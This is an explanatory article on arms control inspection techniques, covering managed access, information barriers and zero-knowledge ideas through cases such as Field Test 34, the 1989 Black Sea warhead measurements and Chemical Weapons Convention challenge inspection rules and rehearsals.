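# Information barriers, managed access and zero-knowledge protocols in arms control inspections

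## What problem do these inspection techniques solve?

Arms control verification means checking that a state keeps its promises about its weapons. Some of this is done remotely, through satellite images and data exchanges. The rest is done on site, where inspectors from another state or an international body examine a base, factory or laboratory belonging to the party being inspected, called the host. The more inspectors can see and measure, the better their chance of catching a violation, but the more they also learn about things the host has good reason to hide. Warheads are the extreme case, because the evidence that would prove a warhead genuine (its materials, their masses and how they fit together) is the same information the host needs to keep secret.

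Governments and physicists have developed three kinds of technique to ease this conflict. Under managed access, the host may cover equipment or close off rooms but must then try to settle the inspectors' doubts by other means. An information barrier is a set of hardware, software and procedures that takes in sensitive measurements and releases only an agreed result, usually yes or no. Physical zero-knowledge protocols let an inspector confirm that two objects match without recording what either contains. They are based on the idea, from cryptography, of proving a statement while revealing nothing else. Most of the early cases came from nuclear and chemical disarmament, and researchers now propose similar methods for checking limits on artificial intelligence development.

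### What hosts protect

A rival who knew the design of a warhead could look for ways to defeat it, and a state without nuclear weapons could use the same knowledge to build one. Hosts also protect work that has nothing to do with the treaty. According to *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, when American officials rehearsed an inspection at their own weapons plants in 1967, they put up barriers and curtains around unrelated activities. A chemical company may worry that a visitor to its plant will learn commercial secrets such as a catalyst, a reaction temperature or the name of a customer.

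Inspections of nuclear weapons also face a legal limit. Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and not "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a state without them to acquire them. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to receive them, make them or seek help in making them. Neither article mentions inspections, so the bar on sharing warhead knowledge comes from how governments interpret the ban on assistance, and their interpretations differ. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012), a review of the British government's research, reports a widely held view that inspectors may not pass on any design information they obtain. The United Kingdom and some others hold that the inspection must not reveal such information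 even to the inspector, in which case an inspector's promise of confidentiality does not help.

The ban on helping other states acquire nuclear weapons matters less between the United States and Russia, since both already have them. The two countries keep secrets from each other mainly for reasons of national security and domestic law.

An inspection can fail in three ways. A host can cheat without being caught, for instance by presenting a dummy for destruction and keeping the real warhead. Inspectors can falsely accuse an honest host, because an instrument misled them or because they guessed. Or a secret can leak, even if the verdict is correct. Preventing one failure tends to make another more likely. Inspectors who treat every oddity as proof of fraud will catch more dummies but also accuse more honest hosts. A host who covers everything will leak very little, but won't convince the inspectors.

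### Field Test 34

An early attempt to quantify the conflict came out of a disarmament offer in the 1960s. The United States proposed to transfer 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union transferred 40,000, with each side destroying warheads to obtain the material. Foreign observers would have to watch the destruction. According to *Project CLOUD GAP*, the Federation of American Scientists' introduction to declassified records, the Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had set up a joint project in 1963 to test whether such measures were technically feasible. The project culminated in Field Test 34, in the summer and autumn of 1967. In an internal U.S. Atomic Energy Commission memorandum, *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), an official recalled that the commission's staff had expected the test to be "of doubtful value".

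The fullest account is the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). Mock inspectors followed 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes through destruction at four of the commission's plants. The inspectors were American military officers, one of them retired, with some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry. They worked in teams of two or four and had to call each object real unless they could give a reason for calling it fake. Specialists from the commission counted every classified fact exposed. Each team worked at one of four access levels, with each level adding to the access allowed at the one below.

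| Access level | What it added | Fakes correctly called | Real weapons correctly called | Classified items exposed while examining weapons | Classified items exposed in the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | External dimensions, weight, features of the case | 3% | 85% | 2 | 34 |
| A2 | A look through open access doors; Geiger counters | 40% | 90% | 4 | 41 |
| A3 | Photographs; neutron and gamma-ray instruments | 53% | 92% | 6 | 60 |
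| A4 | X-ray plates | 62% | 95% | 58 | 112 |

With more access, inspectors caught more cheating and saw more secrets, but the ratio between the two gains varied greatly. Opening a door and running a Geiger counter over the case raised the detection of fakes by 37 percentage points and exposed two more classified items during the weapon examination. The X-ray plates added nine percentage points and exposed 52 more items. Because a raw count gives trivial and vital facts equal weight, the agency also asked anonymous weapons experts to score what the information would be worth to a foreign state. The new information averaged about 9 points at A1, 27 at A3 and 97 at A4. Full access to disassembly, which the inspectors never had, scored 445.

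The detection figures need careful interpretation because the organisers built the fakes to fail at chosen inspection levels. One was a practice bomb with a ball of plutonium hung in foam plastic, which an inspector could see through the access door. A dummy artillery shell was meant to be detectable by the gamma-ray spectrometer, and a dummy bomb by X-rays. The fourth, a converted anti-aircraft missile warhead, was supposed to pass at every level. Perfect inspectors would have caught 0, 25, 50 and 75 percent of the fakes at the four levels, from lowest to highest. The actual inspectors did better than this at the middle levels and worse at the highest, so the figures are a poor guide to how another country's inspectors would fare against another country's fakes.

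The teams also made false accusations. At A1 they called real weapons fake 15 percent of the time, even though they had been told to presume the weapons were real, and the agency attributed some of these errors to guessing. When experts later reviewed the evidence on paper, they identified every object correctly only with complete access, a level that had not been tested. Even then, some experts were only 99 percent sure that the real weapons would explode with full force.

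Many of the leaks had little to do with the instruments. An antenna on the outside of one weapon was long enough to measure, and its length revealed the frequency of the fuzing radar. Inspectors worked out the dimensions of the plutonium or uranium core, the pit, from empty, unclassified shipping containers. One team picked up a speck of material in a workroom, and laboratory analysis revealed another classified fact. The hosts had chosen to hide nothing because they wanted to learn what an unprepared site would reveal. The agency thought that a purpose-built plant, with masked weapons and blended materials, could protect most of the secrets if inspectors saw only the exteriors. But fewer than half of the inspectors' verdicts had been right at that level of access.

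The hosts also cheated in the laboratory, where inspectors analysed the uranium and plutonium recovered from the weapons. Technicians swapped samples or altered the equipment in 187 operations, and the inspectors caught seven, mostly by luck. In one case, they overheard a technician say that someone had changed a part of the mass spectrometer the night before. Three professional scientists from the uranium plant then repeated the analysis and caught none of the 12 deceptions tried on them. Skill had made little difference because the host owned the instruments, and the agency concluded that inspectors would need a laboratory entirely under their own control.

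### The Black Sea experiment

By 1989 the dispute had moved to sea-launched cruise missiles, which are small and often look identical in their nuclear and conventional versions. The Soviet Union wanted the strategic arms treaty under negotiation to limit the nuclear ones. The United States replied that nobody could verify such a limit, and the US Navy objected to any measure that would reveal which of its ships carried warheads. To show that verification was possible, the Soviet government invited American physicists aboard the cruiser *Slava*, near Yalta, on 5 July. They came with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group. Cliff and colleagues report that the US government discouraged the trip because it feared having to return the invitation.

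The physicists rested a germanium detector on the launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. This type of detector measures gamma-ray energies precisely enough to identify the isotopes that emit them. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) describes 24 minutes of readings, with about 393 counts a second on the tube and 11 on the open deck some 30 metres away. The physicists found the signatures of uranium-235 and plutonium-239. They calculated that the detector could have identified both isotopes from up to 4 metres above the warhead, but could have identified the uranium from the side only within 1.5 metres. An inspector would therefore have to come close, and a few centimetres of tungsten around the missile could have hidden the warhead, although a visual check or a simple test could have found the shielding.

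The physicists judged that inspections of this kind do not reveal detailed information about design. However, their readings included traces of uranium-232, which does not occur in nature but forms in reactors, so the Soviet Union must have enriched uranium recovered from used reactor fuel. A ban on cruise missiles would not require anyone to know this. The limits on the visit probably helped to protect other information about the warhead. Thomas Cochran, who led the American team, later suggested that the Soviet hosts allowed a reading from only one position because readings at several distances might have shown the warhead's separate stages and the gap between them.

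Detecting the right isotopes is also not enough to authenticate a warhead. Anderson and colleagues mention a suspicion that the object on the *Slava* was not a warhead, and the fakes of 1967 had also contained plutonium and uranium. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) describes the Soviet side's own system, a neutron detector on a helicopter, which was less intrusive and revealed less, but also established less. Flying past at 30 and 80 metres, it detected a neutron source and identified the part of the ship that held it, but could not distinguish one type of warhead from another.

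The experiment had no follow-up. The two governments left sea-launched cruise missiles out of the treaty and settled in 1990 for annual declarations and a cap of 880 deployed nuclear-armed ones.

### Telling one warhead from three

A cruder measurement did become treaty practice under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. The longer-range SS-25 remained legal, and the Soviet Union planned to station it at former SS-20 bases. American negotiators feared that the sealed canister used to transport the SS-25 might conceal an SS-20. The two missiles could be told apart by their warheads, because an SS-20 carried three and an SS-25 only one.

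FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure the two sides agreed on. In the summer of 1989, an American team visited one base of each kind and measured the fast neutrons coming through the canisters. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark. At later short-notice inspections, the Americans took measurements only from outside the canisters, while the hosts watched and recorded the same data. A missile counted as legal if its reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark; otherwise the host had to open the canister. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could also have one canister of their choice, picked at random, opened.

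The neutron count worked because inspectors only had to tell one warhead from three. A tolerance of 50 percent was good enough for that, and the host risked revealing little design information. The random opening guarded against a host who had found a way to fool the detector. The benchmark resembled what specialists now call a template, a measurement of a reference item against which inspectors compare other items. The method could not show that any particular object was a genuine warhead, but the treaty did not require it to. According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, this was the only verification provision in the INF Treaty that dealt with nuclear components.

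### Counting missiles instead of warheads

The major strategic treaties mostly avoided the problem by limiting things that are large and hard to hide. Taylor (1989) pointed out in *Verified elimination of nuclear warheads* that no treaty had yet eliminated any warheads, and that the INF Treaty let each country keep the warheads it took off its missiles. START I, signed in 1991, attributed a fixed number of warheads to each existing type of missile, whatever a given missile carried (treaty text published by Equipo Nizkor).

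New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, came closer to inspecting the warheads themselves. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and inspectors could choose a deployed missile and count the objects on its front end, which the host could cover. If the host declared one of those objects non-nuclear, inspectors could check it with a neutron detector. This avoids most of the secrecy problem because an object that isn't a warhead has no warhead design to reveal. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, later rehearsed a similar approach in Switzerland for an imagined ban on keeping nuclear weapons at certain bases. Its *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023) describes how inspectors used procedures based partly on New START to confirm that the items before them were not nuclear. Showing that an object is not nuclear doesn't help, however,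 when a state wants credit for destroying a real warhead. New START never required states to prove they had destroyed one, and it didn't limit warheads in storage.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, at the end of the only extension its terms allowed. The INF Treaty had ended in 2019, so after New START expired there was no longer a treaty under which American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's nuclear forces. The International Atomic Energy Agency still inspects nuclear material, mainly in states that have renounced nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention also remains in force, and any member may request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any declared or undeclared site of another member.

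## How does managed access work in a chemical weapons challenge inspection?

Managed access is a way to inspect a site suspected of chemical weapons activity when the site also holds unrelated secrets, as a missile factory or a nuclear weapons store would. It came out of the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The negotiators, who met at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, planned routine inspections of the sites that each state declared, but a state could still make nerve gas in secret at an undeclared site. Challenge inspections would cover undeclared sites, but they could also expose secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

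### The "open invitation" and its critics

In February 1984 Britain argued in its paper *Verification and Compliance* that routine inspections would not necessarily reveal cheating and that challenge inspections were essential. Two months later the United States proposed a draft treaty that provided for challenge inspections anytime and anywhere, at short notice, with no right of refusal. Bernauer's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990) describes this plan, which became known as the "open invitation".

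The Soviet Union and its allies rejected the plan and insisted that the host should make the final decision on access. Delegations from every political group also worried that a state could request an inspection to embarrass a rival or to collect military and commercial intelligence. The United States proposed that a panel of five states, including itself and the Soviet Union, screen requests. Most delegations opposed the panel as discriminatory.

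In July 1986, Britain offered a compromise that would let a host propose an alternative to full access in exceptional cases. The British paper was vague about the alternatives, but delegates later discussed partial access, observation from outside and sampling around the site. The United States did not support this and proposed "managed access" instead. Inspectors would still enter the site, but the host could point out sensitive equipment, documents and areas and suggest how to work around them. In 1987, the Soviet Union dropped its demand to make the final decision and accepted mandatory inspections at all facilities.

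At the end of 1989, the delegates still had to decide what would happen if a host offered an alternative and the other side found it inadequate, which Bernauer calls the "last word" problem. Most Western and Socialist countries wanted the inspection to proceed with full access. Another proposal left the decision to the inspectors, who might then come under political pressure. Some non-aligned countries preferred to refer the dispute to the treaty's executive council, where other states feared it would get stuck.

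### Practice at British nuclear sites

Meanwhile, Britain tested whether a host could open its most secret sites by running six practice challenge inspections at government facilities. According to Hansard (1990), the official record of parliamentary debates, a minister said the purpose was to see whether Britain could demonstrate compliance and still protect its national security.

Cooper (1990), who was technical adviser to the British delegation in Geneva, recalls in *Inspections on Request* that inspectors in the early exercises had to fight for every bit of access, sometimes only to find that the building they had finally entered was empty. They became frustrated, then more suspicious, and demanded more access. The British responded with random selective access, in which the host limits how many places the inspectors may enter but lets them choose which.

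At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the host offered the inspectors access to 20 percent of the bunkers, and some of those they picked held nuclear weapons. The inspectors waited while staff covered the sensitive features, and checks on the staff going in and out ensured that they removed nothing. At a site that designed and produced nuclear weapon components, the host divided one building into about 40 zones and gave access to at most 20 percent of them, with sensitive objects covered. Although the team included a nuclear scientist, the restrictions prevented it from working out what the building was for or what quantities and types of material it handled, according to Cooper.

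Cooper concluded that a host should decide before any inspection what it must hide. It can first offer restricted access, which may be enough, and if not, allow more in stages up to that limit. He also thought cooperating was in the host's own interest, because satisfied inspectors leave sooner and see less. His conclusions came from national exercises, which could not show how a hostile foreign team would behave.

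John Walker of the British Foreign Office later summed up the British experience at a workshop in Washington. His account appears in Tucker (2002), *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Walker thought no building was too sensitive for some form of access, provided the host prepared carefully. He also warned hosts against being too helpful, because this had made inspectors in the trials feel they were being led.

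### From the request to the site

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997. Article IX gives members the right to request a challenge inspection, and Part X of the Verification Annex sets out the procedure. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, contains the text of Part X. The inspectors come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

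A state that wants an inspection sends a request to the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council, which has 41 member states. The request must identify the state to be inspected, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the suspected violation. It must also include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. An American government commentary, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, takes this to mean that the requesting state can withhold sensitive intelligence. The requesting state can also withhold the exact location at first, so that the host has less time to remove evidence.

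The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. Stopping it requires the votes of three-quarters of all Council members, or 31 votes, and neither the requesting state nor the host may take part in the decision. Because the threshold counts every member, a delegate's absence has the same effect as a vote to let the inspection proceed. Tucker adds that many delegates are based in Brussels, so assembling them in time may be difficult. The rule was a compromise with developing countries that had wanted the Council to approve each inspection.

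The host learns the location of the site at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the point of entry. No inspector may be a national of the host or of the state that requested the inspection. The inspectors then present the requested perimeter, which runs at least 10 metres outside any building. The host can propose a different perimeter, but it must enclose the whole of the requested one, so the host cannot use it to leave out a building.

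For an undeclared site, the main deadlines are as follows. A cooperative host can move faster.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours after the request | Last chance for the Executive Council to stop the inspection |
| 12 hours before the inspectors arrive | Host knows the location |
| 12 hours after arrival | Host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after arrival | Host has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
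| 36 hours after arrival | Inspectors are at the perimeter and take over exit monitoring |
| 108 hours after arrival | Inspectors have access inside the perimeter |
| 84 hours after access begins | Inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the host's perimeter becomes final. This gains the host time but does little to limit where inspectors can go, since it must give access within the requested perimeter anyway. In a fictional inspection that 28 experts discussed at the Washington workshop, the two sides agreed on the perimeter on the second day, but the host kept the inspectors outside until the full 108 hours had passed, as the treaty allowed. No state had yet requested a real challenge inspection when the workshop met. Declared sites have shorter deadlines, and at a declared chemical plant inspectors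 get access after a briefing of no more than three hours.

Exit monitoring is meant to stop the host from removing evidence during the delay before access. At first the host logs traffic or films the exits. The inspectors then take over, working in a band up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter, where they may also take air, soil and effluent samples. They can inspect departing vehicles under managed access, but Part X exempts people and their personal cars, so monitoring is better at catching a truckload of shells than a small container in someone's pocket. It also starts late, since a host given the minimum notice of the location may have up to 24 hours before it must begin recording.

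The requesting state may send an observer to follow the inspection and advise the team. The host can refuse, but the final report must record the refusal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the treaty's confidentiality rules do not bind observers as they bind inspectors, which makes the observer a particular risk to secrets. The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, escorts inspectors at American companies. In one British exercise, the person playing the observer had instructions to gather intelligence and a list of things to find out. The hosts confined the observer to a small room, and the observer called a press conference to accuse them of hiding essential information.

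### What the host may hide

Once the inspectors are inside, they and the host negotiate access place by place. Paragraph 48 of Part X gives examples of what the host may do to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and displays, log off computers and turn off devices that show data. It may also restrict what inspectors look for in chemical samples, or let them visit only a certain number of buildings. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. This limits how many people see the secret, but the rest of the team must then rely on a colleague's account.

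Some of these measures hinder inspectors more than others. Covering a computer screen is unlikely to hide a nerve agent production line. Removing papers and logging off computers could matter more, because inspectors use records to check what the host tells them. Walker advised inspectors to follow audit trails and look for anything that did not fit.

The host has a right to hide things, but paragraph 41 obliges it to allow the greatest degree of access, taking into account any constitutional protections for property and against searches. In the United States, for example, if a company refuses consent, the government must seek a criminal warrant, whose terms may affect the inspection. Paragraph 41 also lets the host protect national security, but forbids it to use any of these protections to conceal a violation.

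Under paragraph 42, a host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to offer another way of settling the inspectors' concern. Paragraph 49 requires the same effort to show that any building, container, vehicle or object the inspectors could not fully examine has nothing to do with the suspected violation. Under paragraph 50, the host can do this by, for example, lifting part of a shroud or letting inspectors look into a room from the entrance.

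"Every reasonable effort" obliges the host to try, but the inspectors cannot force entry. Their leverage comes from the final report, which must assess how much access and cooperation they received. The negotiators had argued over who would have the last word, and the treaty divided it between the host, which controls the site, and the inspectors, who control their account of what happened there.

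### Blinded chemical analysis

A chemical sample from a commercial plant can reveal trade secrets as well as the presence of a nerve agent. Paragraph 48 therefore lets the host restrict the analysis to whether the sample contains chemicals listed in the treaty's three schedules (known warfare agents and ingredients for making them) or their degradation products. An agent breaks down over time or when someone tries to destroy it, and its degradation products can show that it was there.

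One way to enforce the restriction is to blind the instrument, usually a gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer. The chromatograph sends the vaporised sample through a long, thin tube, and different compounds come out at different times. The mass spectrometer then breaks up the molecules and records the masses of the charged fragments, which form a pattern characteristic of the compound. An operator with the full data could try to identify everything in the sample. In blinded mode, the software compares the patterns with a library of the agreed chemicals and displays only the matches.

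Blinded analysis resembles an information barrier because the instrument still measures the company's other chemicals, so the host also needs to know that the inspectors will not leave with the raw data. Part X forbids inspectors to keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. The inspectors can bring their own equipment, which gives the host less chance to tamper with it than in the American tests of 1967. Tucker estimates that a host could take four to six hours to examine every item at the point of entry.

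Blinded analysis can miss a weapon that is not in the library. The treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not the schedules list it, so a new agent could be illegal and still produce no match. A clean result is also weak evidence about places nobody sampled. In the fictional inspection, the host refused to let inspectors sample drums of what looked like chemical waste. It offered effluent from the waste-treatment plant instead, and insisted on blinding software. The inspectors found no warfare agents in the effluent, but they could not tell from that result what was in the drums.

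### The odds of random selection

Random selective access limits how many places inspectors see, so its value depends on how likely they are to choose the right one. Suppose that a site has 20 buildings, three of which hold evidence of a violation. The inspectors may enter five and have no idea which are suspicious. They can choose five buildings in C(20,5) = 15,504 ways, and C(17,5) = 6,188 of these avoid all three buildings with evidence. The chance of entering at least one is therefore:

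1 − C(17,5)/C(20,5) = 1 − 6,188/15,504 ≈ 60%

If the host puts all the evidence in one building, the inspectors' chance of finding it falls to 25 percent. To raise that chance to 90 percent, they would need to enter 18 of the 20 buildings. If the evidence were in three buildings, they would need to enter 11.

These figures cast doubt on Cooper's claim that the inspectors' free choice of zones in the nuclear components building practically ruled out chemical weapons in any of them. If inspectors enter eight of 40 zones, a host that keeps everything in a single zone will escape detection four times out of five. The method is more convincing as a deterrent, since a government may not want to run even a one-in-five risk of exposure. It also works better against a large stockpile, which is hard to fit into one zone.

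The calculation assumes that the host cannot move the evidence after the inspectors have chosen, which is why the checks on staff at the bunkers mattered. It also assumes that inspectors recognise evidence when they enter the right building, and shrouds make this less certain. If they had a 50 percent chance of noticing it in each building, their overall chance of finding it in the example with three buildings would drop from 60 to about 34 percent.

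Inspectors with good intelligence can improve on these odds, because paragraph 48 lets them select buildings "of their choice" and go straight to the suspicious ones. In the fictional inspection, however, the host let the inspectors into only five of the 15 rooms in a research laboratory, chosen at random by room number. All five were empty. On the way out, the team leader noticed what looked like a high-security area and asked to see it. The host replied that under random selective access the team could visit only the rooms already selected. Under paragraph 49, the host still had to make a reasonable effort to show that the other rooms were not being used to violate the treaty.

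### One covered machine

Suppose a government suspects an undeclared missile factory of filling shells with nerve agent. One workshop contains a wardrobe-sized machine that tests secret guidance components. In the briefing before access begins, the host identifies the machine as sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspectors include the workshop in their plan anyway, and find the machine under a shroud when they arrive.

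The host first lets the inspectors view the shrouded machine from the doorway. They can see how big it is but not whether any pipes run into it, so they ask for more access. The host lets them walk around the shroud and measure it. In the British exercises, hosts could argue that covered objects were too small to hold anything relevant to the treaty, but this machine is the size of a wardrobe and could contain several shells. The host then lifts the bottom of the shroud, and the inspectors see electrical cables but no chemical supply or drain. They ask to wipe the floor and the outer casing for traces of nerve agent, and the host agrees on condition that the analysis is blinded. If they still have doubts, the host can let one inspector look behind the shroud alone.

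Until that last step, the inspectors have learned almost nothing about missile guidance. The compromise is possible because the host's secret is different from what the inspectors need to know, which is only whether the machine handles chemical agent. Cooper thought the same was true of the nuclear weapons in the British bunkers, because portable instruments using X-rays, ultrasound or neutrons could have shown that the payloads were not chemical. Proving by such methods that a nuclear warhead was genuine would be much harder, a problem Britain and Norway later faced when they rehearsed dismantling a mock weapon.

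The negotiation may also fail. The host can refuse to lift the shroud any further and wait for the 84 hours to run out. The inspectors then have to report what they saw, what the host withheld and how far this kept them from doing their job. They submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their base. The host receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and may ask the OPCW not to circulate confidential details unrelated to chemical weapons. The final version goes to every member state.

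The requesting government might treat the covered machine as evidence of concealment, while the host could point to everything it offered to show. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the Executive Council may address both sides' concerns but cannot decide whether the host broke the treaty. Some developing countries had wanted an international body to rule on violations, but the United States and others insisted that each government should judge for itself. If the Council finds the request abusive, it must consider whether the requesting state should pay some of the costs.

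## What has managed access achieved in practice?

No government appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that none had been requested between 1997 and July 2025. Nor had any member requested an investigation of alleged use, the treaty's other emergency procedure, which sends inspectors to the scene of a reported chemical attack.

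The disputes of 2026 were also handled without challenge inspections. In March, the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) described open cases in Syria, Ukraine and Sudan. In November, the British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* called on the OPCW to identify who had used riot control agents in Ukraine, and on Sudan to finish investigating itself. The evidence on managed access therefore comes from routine industry inspections and from rehearsals.

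### Inspections of the chemical industry

The OPCW carried out about 6,600 routine inspections of declared sites between April 1997 and October 2017, according to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. For 2025 it planned 200 inspections of the chemical industry, 130 of them at plants that make organic chemicals outside the treaty's schedules. It expected to return to the usual 241 in 2026. But in November 2026 a quarter of its €83 million annual budget was missing, mainly because the United States had not paid its full dues, according to Reuters' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The Director-General told staff that operational activities would pause in December.

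Hosts of routine inspections can protect trade secrets in several ways. At plants making unscheduled chemicals, the treaty lets them use the same managed access rules as in a challenge inspection. Inspectors have a duty of confidentiality, and the host can insist on blinded chemical analysis. Tucker reports that the OPCW's software had five levels of blinding in 2002. The highest level showed only whether the sample contained any chemical from Schedule 1, the list that includes the main warfare agents. The chemist could not see which chemical it was, whether the match was exact or partial, or whether the machine was working properly. Experts at the 2002 Washington workshop thought blinding seriously reduced the value of sampling and suggested that inspectors instead offer to do the analysis in front of the host.

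The record of routine inspections shows that chemical companies can tolerate them. It is weaker evidence about challenge inspections, because a government expects inspectors at a plant it has declared and has little reason to keep an illegal weapon there.

### What the rehearsals found

By 2002, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had held practice challenge inspections with teams of about ten. A real inspection of a large site could need many more people. Experts from eight countries at the Washington workshop therefore imagined 30 inspectors going to a 700-acre chemical complex.

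The first difficulty was getting the inspectors to the host country. The OPCW has no aircraft of its own, and in the scenario two airlines flew there, each with room for only ten passengers per flight. The equipment weighed six tonnes. The experts recommended sending a small advance party to start discussing the perimeter and watching the gates.

The OPCW estimated that, once inside, the team could collect and analyse only five to seven samples in the 84 hours allowed, so inspectors would need a good idea of where to look. They would also need to understand their hosts. In a Brazilian exercise, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three-quarters of what they heard. Another practice team arrived at a commercial chemical plant during a shift change, when dozens of vehicles were leaving. It could not search them all, so it concentrated on tankers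 and large trucks carrying drums.

Hosts varied in how much they helped. Chemical companies gave some of the best briefings during routine inspections, while American military sites tended to make their briefings during exercises as uninformative as possible. The experts also noticed that a host could propose a larger perimeter than the inspectors had asked for, which would look generous but give it more places to hide things.

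The British trials had suggested that a well-prepared host could protect even very sensitive buildings. Workshop participants were less sure what inspectors gained from managed access. Some thought the fictional inspection team should not have accepted a random choice of five laboratory rooms, because random selection works best on buildings that look alike and serve the same purpose, such as rows of bunkers. Several thought the inspectors should have walked through the whole laboratory with the doors open before choosing five rooms to examine closely. These were expert judgements, and the workshop had no detection rates to compare with those of Field Test 34.

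Some of the logistical problems remain. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the treaty's 193 members had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had given the OPCW no information about radio frequencies. The OPCW warned that gaps like these could seriously delay a response. The OPCW also loses experience because inspectors normally have to leave after seven years. Since late 2024, it has been able to rehire some of them.

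### Why has nobody asked?

A former chief inspector of the OPCW took the lack of requests for challenge inspections as a good sign. *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* (Gade, 2013) attributed it to trust between members. But members have not always trusted each other. The United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States of violating it at Guantanamo Bay, yet none of them asked for an inspection.

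The political risk of requesting an inspection is a more convincing explanation. The treaty sets no standard of evidence for a request, so the decision to make one is political. Many governments would be insulted by a request made without private talks first, but those talks could give a guilty state time to remove the evidence. The accused state might also retaliate by requesting an inspection of its accuser.

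Governments may also be unwilling to share what they know. The treaty lets them keep their sources secret, but inspectors with only a few days on site need precise leads. Workshop participants expected that anything shown to the Executive Council would probably leak, because delegates pass it on to their governments. Tucker suspected that this was why the United States did not request an inspection of Iran after accusing it in 2000 of holding several thousand tonnes of chemical agent.

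A government that accepted these drawbacks might still get an inconclusive report. Workshop participants thought a violator would almost certainly keep inspectors out of a building full of chemical shells, since refusing access would do less political damage than being caught. They expected inspectors to find suspicious discrepancies at most. If inspectors found nothing, the suspected state could claim that the OPCW had cleared it. The long wait for a first challenge inspection has made this worse, because people now expect it to expose a clear violation. Participants would have liked one or two inspections a year, so that they became ordinary, but struggled to think of a case serious enough to justify a request where making one wouldn't do too much political damage.

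The OPCW points to the missions that members have requested instead. Over the past decade it has sent teams to Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom in response to the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals. Some of these missions were technical assistance visits, which a government requests for itself. After three such visits to Ukraine, the OPCW confirmed that battlefield samples contained CS, a riot control agent that the treaty bans as a method of warfare.

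These missions are a good substitute for an investigation of alleged use, especially when the victim's government wants help, but a poor one for a challenge inspection, because they give inspectors no right to enter a suspected factory against the host's wishes. The OPCW's staff also have no power to open an investigation on their own initiative. The Director-General said in March 2026 that he had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further action on Sudan.

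### Syria after Douma

The best-documented argument over using the procedure concerns Syria. On 7 April 2018 a chlorine attack on Douma, a rebel-held town, killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. They hit one of these, the Barzah research centre near Damascus, with 76 missiles.

Greengarden, then an American law student, argued that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead. He reasoned that if they knew enough to choose targets, they could also draw a perimeter. He also answered the usual objections. Several countries could make the request together, which would reduce the risk of retaliation against any one of them. Thousands of videos of the attacks were already public, so nobody would have to reveal secret intelligence. The Executive Council was unlikely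 to stop the inspection, because at least twelve of its 41 members had supported the airstrikes.

These answers address the politics of an inspection better than the search itself. Videos of victims could justify a request, but they could not show inspectors where Syria kept its chemicals. The OPCW had already inspected Barzah twice, under a special Council decision that entitled its teams to enter every room, and had seen nothing that violated the treaty. Greengarden doubted those results. Syria had postponed the first visit on security grounds, so the inspection took place about five weeks after the notice, and the team still did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have given Syria much less warning. But chlorine has many legal uses, and a cylinder breaks the treaty only if someone intends to use it as a weapon. Syria might also have refused to let the inspectors in.

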